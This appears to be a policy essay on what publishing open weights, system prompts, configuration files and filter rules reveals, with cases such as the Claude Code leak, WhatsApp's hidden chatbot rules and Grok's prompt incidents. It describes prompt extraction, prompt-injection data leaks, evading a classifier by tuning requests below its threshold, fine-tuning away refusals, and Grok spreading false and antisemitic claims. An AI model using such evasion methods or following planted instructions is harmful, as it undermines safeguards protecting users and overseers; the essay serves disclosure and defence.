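Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. The second term, expected harm without the release, is never zero, because people would still have search engines, textbooks, other open models and closed models. The industry letter that Microsoft hosts rightly points out that closed models can also be breached and misused. The difference can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

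The idea became prominent in the debate through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Basdevant and colleagues summarise the six steps of its framework, which are easiest to follow with an example such as scam emails:

1. Specify the threat: criminals use the model to write convincing messages.
2. Analyse the existing risk: they already write such messages by hand or with other tools.
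3. Analyse the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Present evidence of the added risk: does the new model actually produce more victims?
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was not enough to determine how much open models added to risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that people who disagreed about misuse had often studied different steps of the framework under different assumptions. For instance, a study showing that a model can write a scam email addresses the threat but doesn't test whether spam filters would catch the email.

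Developers can't measure expected harm directly, so they compare test scores, as OpenAI did. Scores leave out other factors, such as how easy each model is to run and fine-tune, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge they ignored. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one graphics processor, while Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If two such models had the same score, many more people could use the tested ability in the smaller one.

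A model's own scores may not reflect some harms. For example, attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The meaning of "low marginal risk" also depends heavily on the baseline, which could be a web search for one developer and GLM-5.3 for another.

### When each release raises the baseline

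Suppose that expected harm from AI misuse starts at 100 units, and ten developers publish models one after another, each adding 3. Every one of them can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3, yet expected harm ends up at 130. If $H_k$ is the expected harm after release number $k$, the separate additions sum to the whole increase:

$$(H_1 - H_0) + (H_2 - H_1) + \dots + (H_n - H_{n-1}) = H_n - H_0$$

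Limiting each addition therefore does not limit the total. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of capability without any single release making a clear jump.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up its benefits. This is a reasonable argument for a developer deciding today, but it doesn't justify the earlier releases that created the baseline. It is weaker for a company that publishes a model every few months, since it may be comparing each model with its own previous release. Such a company should also estimate the harm added by all its releases together.

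Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. For example, a developer could decide never to publish weights that reach High after hostile fine-tuning, whatever competitors publish. The drawback is that once a competitor has published a model above that limit, the rule would block releases that add very little risk. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, this drawback is acceptable because estimates of added risk are noisy and nobody can reverse a mistaken release.

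Society's defences also change. If software companies learn to repair flaws faster, the same model does less damage, so a rise in capability may not bring an equal rise in harm. Tse and colleagues include this in their framework and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds. But they also suggest lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier, which again makes the amount of testing depend on a moving baseline. A model well below the frontier in two years could be more dangerous than any open model available today.

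The objection is a good reason not to use marginal risk as the only test. Marginal risk is still useful alongside a fixed ceiling, because a model under the ceiling can add more harm than its benefits justify.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a release adds depends partly on how soon someone else would have added the same thing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models and estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

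Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months overall, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The gap would disappear if both trends continued, but a short data series is weak evidence that they will. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

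These figures compare large models running on professional hardware. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. A lone hobbyist is therefore more than four months behind, while a well-funded group that can rent enough hardware may not be.

The lag gives developers some warning. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, has called closed models good indicators of what open ones may later be able to do. A developer planning an open release can prepare tests for the dangerous abilities that testers found in closed models half a year earlier. OpenAI has rated its closed model Astra as critically capable of cyberattacks, so developers of open models should be preparing for that level now.

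The lag between open and closed models also limits how much harm one developer can prevent by withholding weights. If it withholds a model that matches the closed frontier, another open model will probably catch up within months, so much of the harm that publishing would add is limited to those months. Withholding can still prevent a great deal of harm if defenders use the time as well as they used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

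### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that gets a bad test result has few good ways to repair a finished model. If it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the published weights. "Unlearning", which means training a model to forget something, tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite leading unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

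Filtering the pre-training data happens earlier and leaves less for an adversary to recover. AISI considers it one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, along with audits with full access to the model.

The best evidence for filtering is the biology study Casper took part in with AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models with later defences, and showed no significant loss of other performance. According to AISI, Anthropic also found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Casper calls his study's result a proof of concept and says accurate filtering is very hard at scale.

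OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Besides filtering out hazardous material, it cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, and compared the two models on biology. They found that gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the cut seemed to have no substantial effect.

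The two findings may be compatible. Halving a dataset can leave the same fact in many other documents, whereas the AISI researchers tried to remove all the dangerous material. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an adversary might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology, since training it on less made so little difference. But this is weak reassurance, because they also list restoring the filtered documents as an untested way to make the model more capable.

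Even if thoroughly filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a dangerous procedure, the model can still use one that somebody pastes into the conversation or that it finds through a search tool. Researchers also do not know precisely which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can remove a lot of harmless biology and still miss text that teaches a dangerous ability.

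The gpt-oss study gives another reason to doubt that filtering training data would work in cybersecurity, where offensive and defensive skills overlap. Most of the model's failures on hacking tasks came from general problems such as managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon. If those were the main obstacles, a model's hacking ability will rise as it gets better at long programming tasks, even if its developer has removed every hacking manual from the training data. Removing enough code to prevent that would probably ruin the model for ordinary programmers.

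Developers also have to filter training data before pre-training, the most expensive part of training. A developer that might publish a model's weights should therefore decide whether to publish them before pre-training begins.

### Turning results into a decision

If the worst-case version exceeds the ceiling, the developer should not publish those weights. It can keep the model on its own servers, publish a less capable one or train again on filtered data. If the worst-case version is under the ceiling and no better than models people can already run, publication is much easier to defend. If it is under the ceiling but clearly ahead of those models, the decision is difficult, and the developer has to weigh the added harm against benefits such as better research and stronger defences.

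Noise matters most when two models seem equal, because a test that finds no significant difference may be too imprecise to detect one. In the gpt-oss study, some margins of error were several percentage points wide. Because publication is permanent, the developer should ask whether it would still publish if the true figure were at the worse end of that margin.

A test result applies only to the model tested. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss whose capabilities it considered similar to those of the released model. That is a sensible way to save time if little changes afterwards, but late training or new tools can make the result obsolete. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only as a hosted service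 is such a change.

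## What publishing system prompts and configuration files gives away

A system prompt is text, so a developer can read it before publishing and see what it would reveal. It usually contains instructions for one product and little that would help an attacker. The exceptions are specific items, such as a password an engineer pasted in and forgot, which the developer can remove first.

### What the files contain

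OpenAI instructs Codex never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects system prompts on his blog, quoted the rule in April 2026. According to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), by the German research centre RC Trust, OpenAI added the rule after users noticed an odd preoccupation with goblins.

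Other rules deal with copyright, tone and taste. The Greek news site in.gr, relaying a Washington Post article, reports that Anthropic forbids Claude to reproduce even one verse of a song and that OpenAI bans stock phrases such as "If you want" from ChatGPT's answers. xAI tells Grok that it has no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 lets the model insist on kindness from someone who insults it. Developers can reverse such rules quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how Anthropic first let Claude write sexual or violent fiction within limits, then within months prohibited graphic versions entirely.

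Most system prompt text covers routine matters such as how to use tools. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, sorted the words of 407 prompts from 62 companies by function. About 58% dealt with tools and how to use them, 12% with formatting and style, and 5% with safety. The researchers also found 639 lines about tools with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", but only 56 about harmful content. Their simple sorting program classified only 35 of 48 sampled passages correctly, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but such errors probably wouldn't reverse the gap between tools and safety.

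Tool instructions are typically practical. For instance, Claude Code's prompt directs the model to an online index of the product's documentation when a user asks what Claude Code can do. The more tools a product has, the more of these instructions it needs. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, obtained prompts from popular chatbots that ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr.

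AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) puts the prompt for Anthropic's Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, with about 2,500 on safety and users' wellbeing. The leaked copy that Patsakis and colleagues analysed for the same model had 17,501 words. The two copies may come from different dates or from accounts with different tools switched on, and extraction can miss or garble text. Nearly all the prompts in Patsakis and colleagues' collection came from leaks or reconstructions that nobody outside the companies can fully verify.

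Patsakis and colleagues compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety took up about a third of the published text but only 9% of the leaked text, because most of the additional material described tools. Publishing the rules on behaviour therefore discloses much less than publishing everything the model receives, and a developer should decide which of the two it intends to publish.

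### Showing attackers which rules to work around

Suppose a bank tells its chatbot not to discuss an account until the customer has passed an identity check, unless the request comes from branch staff. Anyone who reads that rule can try claiming to work at a branch. The bank's customers would bear most of the harm, which could be serious. But the exception was unsafe before it was published, because the model had no way to check a user's claim to be staff. The bank can delete the exception the same day, but a lasting fix would be to have ordinary software check the person's identity before the model receives any account data.

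Outsiders can often recover hidden prompts. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) found this for all eleven models it tested, so safety should not depend on a prompt's secrecy. If a rule must hold even against someone who has read it, the operator needs to back it up outside the prompt, with a filter, a permission check or training.

Many companies rely on secrecy, at least in the prompt itself. In a sample covering all 62 companies, Patsakis and colleagues found that 35 had some written defence against manipulation. Most of those relied solely on telling the model not to reveal its instructions. This can backfire. In 2023 a user got GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, to output its prompt, which included a rule against revealing the rules. Willison (2023), in *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, recommended that developers not try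 to prevent such leaks, because trying only makes the eventual leak more embarrassing.

There is still a reasonable case for secrecy. Neumann and colleagues accept that it can serve legitimate purposes, such as making safety mechanisms harder for users to identify and get around. Extracting a prompt takes effort, may produce a false copy and gives the host a chance to notice the attempts. AI World reports that extraction has become harder over time. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) argued that an attacker who knows the system prompt no longer has to guess what surrounds the malicious text and can word it to fit.

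This advantage was small in the nearest available measurement. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads during a task could make it leak personal data. When the planted message referred only to "the model" and "the user", the attack succeeded 12.69% of the time. Much as defenders of secrecy would expect, using the correct names of both raised success by 4.1%, while getting either name wrong lowered it to 11.1%.

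But two names are far less than a whole prompt, and the researchers did not test what an attacker gains from having the full text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) treats extracting a prompt and bypassing safety restrictions as separate goals, and warns that success at one does not prove success at the other.

A better experiment would have equally skilled attackers target the same product, give half of them its system prompt, and compare how often and how quickly each group succeeds. Without such results, a developer should assume that publishing the prompt saves attackers some time. This matters little if the product has other safeguards. If it has none, the developer should add some before deciding whether to publish, because the product is at risk even if the prompt stays private.

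### Passwords and internal addresses

The most urgent harm comes from exposing credentials, meaning passwords and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that system prompts often contain them. An engineer might put a database key in the prompt so that a shop's chatbot can look up orders. Anyone who obtains the key can then query the database without going through the chatbot or its filters. This harms both the shop and the customers whose names and addresses are in the database.

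These secrets are badly protected even when the prompt is unpublished. Eight in ten models leaked secrets from their prompts in the capture-the-flag exercise reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). The paper also cites a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users and companies set up for particular purposes. The study found that 92.2% could be made to reveal their instructions, though many of those instructions presumably contained nothing worth stealing.

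The operator has to cancel the key as well as delete it from the prompt, because anyone who copied it can still use it. The operator also has to issue a new key and check the records for signs that someone else used the old one. The new key should stay out of the prompt. The model can write a request such as "look up order 1234", and separate software can add the key and send the request, so the model never has the key and cannot repeat it.

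For the same reason, blacking out a credential in the published copy of a prompt but leaving it in the live one is a mistake, because somebody could still get it from the chatbot. A developer that finds a credential while preparing a prompt for publication has found a fault in its product and should fix it even if it decides not to publish.

Internal addresses are usually less serious. An attacker can learn from them which systems exist and what they are called, but would still need a login to enter a properly protected system. Tool descriptions can give away similar information. Swept AI, a company that tests AI agents for weaknesses, found agents in live use that would disclose the tools and programming interfaces they could call, along with the full documentation. An operator can remove addresses from a published prompt without making it much less informative. If the addresses have already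 leaked, the operator should check that every system behind them requires a login, which is more useful than renaming the systems.

### Product design and the Claude Code leak

Prompts can also be trade secrets. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito point out that many products run on a model anyone can use, so the prompt is the product's "secret sauce" and someone who has it can essentially reproduce the product. For example, OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them, out of written instructions developed with teachers and other specialists. Willison obtained what he believes is the full text by asking the chatbot for it, and a rival could give much the same text to another model.

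The harm from publishing a prompt falls mainly on the company that wrote it, and is worst for a small company with little else to sell. It is hard to repair because competitors will still know the prompt's good ideas after the company replaces it. A company that deliberately publishes a prompt will generally also lose any claim that the text is a trade secret.

It is less clear how much rivals gain from such text. Patsakis and colleagues compared prompts from different companies by looking for shared five-word sequences. Half of the sequences in a prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another programming agent, and the two products introduced themselves in the same sentence with only the name changed. Prompts for browser assistants from Anthropic and Perplexity overlapped by 40%, although the text cannot show whether either company copied the other. Other pairs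 of programming agents had prompts with very similar meanings but almost no shared wording. Companies that build similar products seem to arrive at similar instructions on their own, which makes any one prompt less valuable as a secret.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally disclosed much more when it published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. The release included a debugging file called a source map, which links the compressed code a computer runs to the readable code engineers wrote. The file led to an archive on Anthropic's own storage that held about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, posted the discovery on X on 31 March.

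It contained the prompts and much that no system prompt would include. InfoQ describes around 40 tools, each with its own permission controls, and code for coordinating several agents at once. It also contained unreleased features, including a mode in which Claude Code would organise its memory while the user was away, as well as internal code names for models. One part, "Undercover Mode", added instructions telling the model not to reveal such code names when it contributed to public software projects.

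Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It withdrew the package, but programmers had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

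Opinions differ on how much the leak hurt Anthropic. On the day it happened, before anyone could know what competitors would do with the code, VentureBeat's *Claude Code’s source code appears to have leaked* (2026) called it a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Nolan reports that rivals could use the code to work out how Claude Code directs the model and to improve their own products. Others argued on InfoQ that determined people already had the important parts, because Anthropic had always shipped the compressed code and the prompts inside the program.

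The second view is convincing about the prompts. *Arbiter* (2026) extracted Claude Code's prompt, about 78,000 characters long, from the public npm package. It took the prompts for two competing products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, from code that those companies publish deliberately. If OpenAI and Google can publish their prompts and still compete, the prompt text was probably a small part of Anthropic's loss. The readable code, with its comments and original names, and the plans for unreleased features were more valuable disclosures.

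Prompts also go out of date. Anthropic was editing Claude Code's prompt again by 16 April, and Patsakis and colleagues found that companies often replace thousands of words between versions. Software that coordinates agents probably stays useful to a rival for longer. A company worried about competitors therefore has more reason to protect its agent software than its prompts, and can publish the prompts while keeping the software private.

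### Filter thresholds and lists of dangerous techniques

Filter rules need more caution than prompts, and the danger depends on which parts become public. Suppose a classifier gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and the host blocks anything above 0.8. Knowing the threshold is of little use to someone who can't see the scores, but someone who also has a copy of the classifier can reword a dangerous request on their own computer until it scores 0.79, then send only that version to the service.

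An attacker who doesn't have the classifier has to experiment on the live service, where each blocked attempt gives the host a chance to notice the pattern and close the account. Secrecy therefore protects a filter more than it protects a prompt. Publishing a blocklist of forbidden terms creates the same weakness as publishing thresholds, because a reader can immediately find a word that isn't on the list.

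The harm from disclosing a filter's threshold depends on what the filter blocks. A leaked threshold for a swearing filter will mostly embarrass the operator, while one for a filter that blocks help with weapons could lead to harm to people who have never used the service. The operator can quickly lower the threshold, but the filter will then block more innocent questions, and the change may not be enough if the classifier itself has leaked.

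A developer may write a list of dangerous techniques so that a classifier can detect them. If the list is detailed enough, attackers could use it as a guide, and changing the filter afterwards would not take that information away from anyone who had read it. Such lists are the main exception to the rule that instructions transfer almost no capability. They belong in a separate file from the start, so that nobody publishes them by accident with the rest of the prompt.

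Few ordinary system prompts seem likely to contain much of this, since so little of their text is about harmful content. The developer still has to check its own prompt, because an average across 407 prompts is not a reliable guide to what a single prompt contains.

### Rules that embarrass the company

In October 2026, people learned about the instructions behind WhatsApp's support chatbot through another accident. Redact, a US privacy company, examined 545 of WhatsApp's help pages and found 102 blocks of instructions in the code of 80, according to TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*. The blocks were not visible on the pages, but anyone could read them in the source code.

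Some of the rules limited what the chatbot could tell users about their rights. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), relaying an investigation by Wired, reports that the chatbot was told not to recommend contacting a data protection authority when someone complained about deleting an account. It was also told not to mention privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the user brought them up. Yet WhatsApp's European privacy notice acknowledges the right to complain to a regulator.

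Meta, which owns WhatsApp, blamed a technical error for the exposure and said it wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. That explains why a chatbot should not interpret the law or predict the outcome of a lawsuit, but not why it should avoid telling people that a regulator exists. Redact acknowledged that most of the instructions had legitimate purposes, and some protected users, such as a rule against suggesting that children lie about their age. The files show only Meta's instructions, so they don't establish how the chatbot actually answered anyone.

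RBC-Ukraine reports that Wired's journalists confirmed the text in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, and that Meta had removed it from the live pages by 18 October. The archived copies are still available. Removing the instructions from a web page does not by itself change what the chatbot follows, and it would not help a user with a complaint.

Disclosure damaged Meta's reputation, but that is a poor reason for secrecy, because the hidden rule harmed users and publication let them find out about it. A developer that would be ashamed to publish a rule should usually change it, or explain it if it has a good purpose that outsiders might miss.

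### Sorting configuration files

Developers can publish most settings that affect what users experience. For example, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, publishing the value would have helped users understand why the answers got worse, and it would have been almost useless to an attacker. The same is true of rules about tone and formatting, and of descriptions of tools that users can already operate. Developers who publish a model's weights have to publish the technical files needed to load it anyway.

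Other files are suitable for publication once the developer has removed certain items:

- **Tool definitions.** The developer should take out internal addresses and customer names, and perhaps features it has not announced. What remains still tells users what the agent can do.
- **Standing instructions for agents**, such as a CLAUDE.md file. These are mostly working habits, but people write them for colleagues and may include private details. Any credentials have to come out of the live file too.
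- **Permission rules.** Users should know that an agent asks before it deletes a file. The exact list of commands that need no approval is riskier, because an attacker could use it to compose a command that runs without anyone seeing it.
- **Filter policies.** The categories that a filter blocks tell users what to expect and let them challenge a mistake. Thresholds and lists of terms add little to that and help people evade the filter.

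A developer should withhold its classifiers, the thresholds and blocklists for serious harms, and the signals it uses to flag suspicious accounts. These work better when attackers have to discover them through the live service. It should also withhold detailed lists of dangerous techniques, because that information is itself harmful. A developer that publishes a classifier alongside its model weights should expect attackers to practise against it, and should not rely on the same classifier for its own service.

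These categories describe typical files, and a single line can change which category a file belongs in. The comparison below also assumes that the developer has already removed credentials and any instructions that would be dangerous on their own.

| | Weights | System prompts | Deployment settings | Filter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Impossible, and old copies keep working | Copies of the text remain, but the operator can replace the live prompt the same day | Old values remain public, but the operator can change the live ones at once | Copies remain; a new threshold takes hours, a new classifier much longer |
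| **Capability transferred** | The whole model | Almost none, though a rival may learn how the product works | Almost none | Little; a published classifier lets others detect the same content |
| **Loss of control** | Holders can run and change the model without the developer | None over the service | None over the service | The host keeps the filter, but it may stop less until the host changes it |
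| **Help to attackers** | Potentially great, since they can remove trained refusals | Probably modest if other safeguards are in place | Usually slight; more if the settings show which actions need no approval | Potentially great, especially if they have the classifier too |
| **Readability** | Nobody can reliably read behaviour from the numbers | Anyone can read the text, though it may run to 70 pages | Mostly clear to engineers; others may need an explanation | Blocklists are easy to read; classifiers are themselves weights |

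## How to publish a system prompt so that it informs

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started inserting the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, one person asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the alleged genocide and of an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI had not published Grok's system prompt, so outsiders could not see what instructions Grok had been given.

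### What outsiders could check about Grok

More than a day later, xAI posted a statement, quoted by VentureBeat, saying that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's future prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). That February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee who changed the prompt without approval.

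xAI's May statement confirms that somebody changed the prompt and roughly why, but it doesn't give the wording. The wording that circulated came from Grok's own answers, which described an instruction to accept the genocide story as real and to bring it up "even if the query is unrelated". The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, a post by a group of AI forecasters, reproduces this text but warns that Grok may have hallucinated it. The text fits Grok's behaviour closely, but that is weak confirmation, since a model making up an explanation would have had the same behaviour to explain.

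In July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time the prompt was public. Willison picked out two instructions as the likely cause, one to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and the other not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed a directive from the prompt on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

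xAI's own account of the incident then blamed different lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The public file had therefore led a careful reader to the wrong text. An oversight would explain the gap as well as concealment would, because xAI was updating the files by hand. Willison urged the company to have them update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

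The same files were more useful a few days later. On 15 July xAI reported two faults in Grok 4, its newest model. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. xAI published its corrections, and Willison could match each new line to the fault it addressed. In one line, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

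Even the prompt's exact text would not have fully explained the July remarks. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, observed that a small change to the prompt can't push other models into Nazism, which suggests that Grok's training had left it unusually easy to push. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

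### The case for public prompts and specs

The AI Futures Project argues that editing the prompt is the easiest way to bias a model that is already in use. One person can do it in minutes, without retraining the model. If every edit becomes public, that person has to expect journalists and customers to read it. The group's other example is Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew Black and brown people as Vikings and Nazi soldiers. The group traces this to an instruction in the prompt to include different genders and ethnicities in every picture of people and not to reveal the rule.

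Those faults were obvious to anyone who saw the output. The group worries more about influence that users would not notice. A chatbot could gradually steer people towards a good opinion of its owner, or suggest a particular company's antidepressant to someone who feels sad. Each answer would look reasonable on its own, so outsiders might never suspect an instruction unless they could read it. Models differ in how readily they follow such instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often complies with instructions in the system prompt to assert things it knows to be false.

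The group's long-term concern is whom a far more capable AI would obey. A model spec might require it to follow the chief executive's orders always, or only when they are legal and have gone through normal company procedures. If the spec is public, people can object to the first rule, which is dangerous, before the AI is powerful enough for it to matter. This argument relies on the group's forecast of vastly superhuman AI within five to ten years, but the examples about political opinions and advertising are enough to justify publishing a chatbot's prompt even if that forecast is wrong.

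A company can also train values into a model without writing them in any prompt. The AI Futures Project concedes this, so it asks companies to publish specs too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes an example in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies. Somebody extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It described the model's intended character and whose instructions it should follow, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. Anthropic had used the document in training, so its content was in the weights. The newest constitution (Anthropic's equivalent of a spec) that the company had published by then was a 1,200-word text from 2023. It published a much fuller one in January 2026.

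A dishonest company could publish a harmless spec while training on a secret one. But training usually takes weeks or months and involves many people, any of whom could object or tell someone. Publishing both the system prompt and the spec therefore removes the quick, private way to manipulate a model and leaves a slow one that is harder to hide.

The AI Futures Project proposes that if a spec lists dangerous techniques the model must not mention, the company should black out that passage and state what kind of material it contains and why it is hidden. Outside specialists would then confirm that the passage matches the company's description and contains no other instructions that should alarm the public.

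This is a good compromise as long as the specialists see the text the product actually uses and see it again after every change. Otherwise a company could get approval for a list of bomb-making techniques and add a line about a sponsor a month later. As a precaution, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden passage, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The specialists can confirm that the code matches what they reviewed, and the public can see when the code changes. The company should add some random characters to the passage before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess at a short passage by hashing the guess.

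### What a complete publication contains

If a published prompt is to explain a product's behaviour, including its behaviour last month, the developer needs to meet six requirements:

1. Cover every product, including coding agents, bots inside other services and any text that the developer adds to requests through its API.
2. Include everything the model receives: tool descriptions, instructions that come with optional features, and reminders that a filter inserts into a conversation. Each needs a note of when it applies.
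3. Keep every version, with the time it went live and the time it was withdrawn. This has to include faulty and unauthorised versions. The most important version of Grok's prompt in May 2025 was in use for only a few hours.
4. Give a reason for each significant addition or removal.
5. Mark each place where something is missing, and say what kind of material it is.
6. Publish automatically from the system that deploys the prompt, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

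The API belongs on the list because developers sometimes add text there that their business customers can't see. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, although he had not supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted what seemed to be the full text, including a setting for answer length, but Willison could not confirm it. Someone building a product on that API would reasonably want to know about such a setting.

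Real prompts are also templates, and the published copy should show which parts change. The Grok prompt that xAI released in May 2025 had lines about searching the web that appeared only when search was switched on, and Claude's prompt has a slot for the current date. A single filled-in copy would leave out any lines that were switched off at the time.

Reasons matter most for removals, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the developer abandoned the rule or trained the behaviour into the model so thoroughly that the line is no longer needed. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) includes an automated comparison that lists several rules Anthropic dropped between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Among them were rules against inviting users to keep talking, which were meant to discourage dependence on the chatbot. With one sentence beside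 the deletion, Anthropic could have told readers concerned about lonely users whether it had changed its mind or solved the problem in training.

### How well companies do this now

Anthropic's archive of system prompts is the best any company offers for a consumer chatbot. It has covered the Claude web and mobile apps since August 2024. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted prompts for 13 models, several with more than one update. Each model now has its own page, with dated versions in a format software can easily read. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a version dated 9 November 2026, so the archive is still active.

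Dated versions let outsiders track how a system prompt changes. Willison built a public tool that compares them, and noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data. Willison can only guess at the reason for the change, but he doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

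The archive has never been complete. When Anthropic launched it in 2024, researchers noticed that it omitted the instructions for Artifacts, a feature that opens a window for code and documents beside the chat. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had released the prompts before Artifacts became generally available, and promised to add more details. In May 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) had to rely on a leak for the tool instructions. In September 2026 the archive still lacked the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

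Such omissions can mislead people who read the archive carefully. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't include the rule, so a reader comparing the two might conclude that Anthropic had dropped it. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the feature, the model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a separate block of instructions outside the published text. This account could be wrong, like Grok's. If it is right, Anthropic moved the rule to a place the public can't see. The Opus 5 prompt also names six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may insert during a conversation, for example when a classifier detects something, but its section on them explains the purpose of only one.

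Sources disagree on whether xAI still publishes its prompts. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the company regularly releases them in full, although it gave December 2025 as the latest update. Willison had written in April that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish its chat systems' prompts. xAI's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, resolves most of the disagreement. In September 2026 the Grok prompts were still public there, but the company had last updated them on 18 November 2025. It had changed other projects on the page as recently as 10 September.

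The company is therefore maintaining an old archive and no longer keeping its May 2025 promise. An unofficial collection, elifuzz, lists a Grok 4.2 prompt from February 2026 in which Grok leads a team of other agents, which suggests that Grok's prompts did not stay the same for ten months. The GitHub files are not a reliable guide to what Grok does today.

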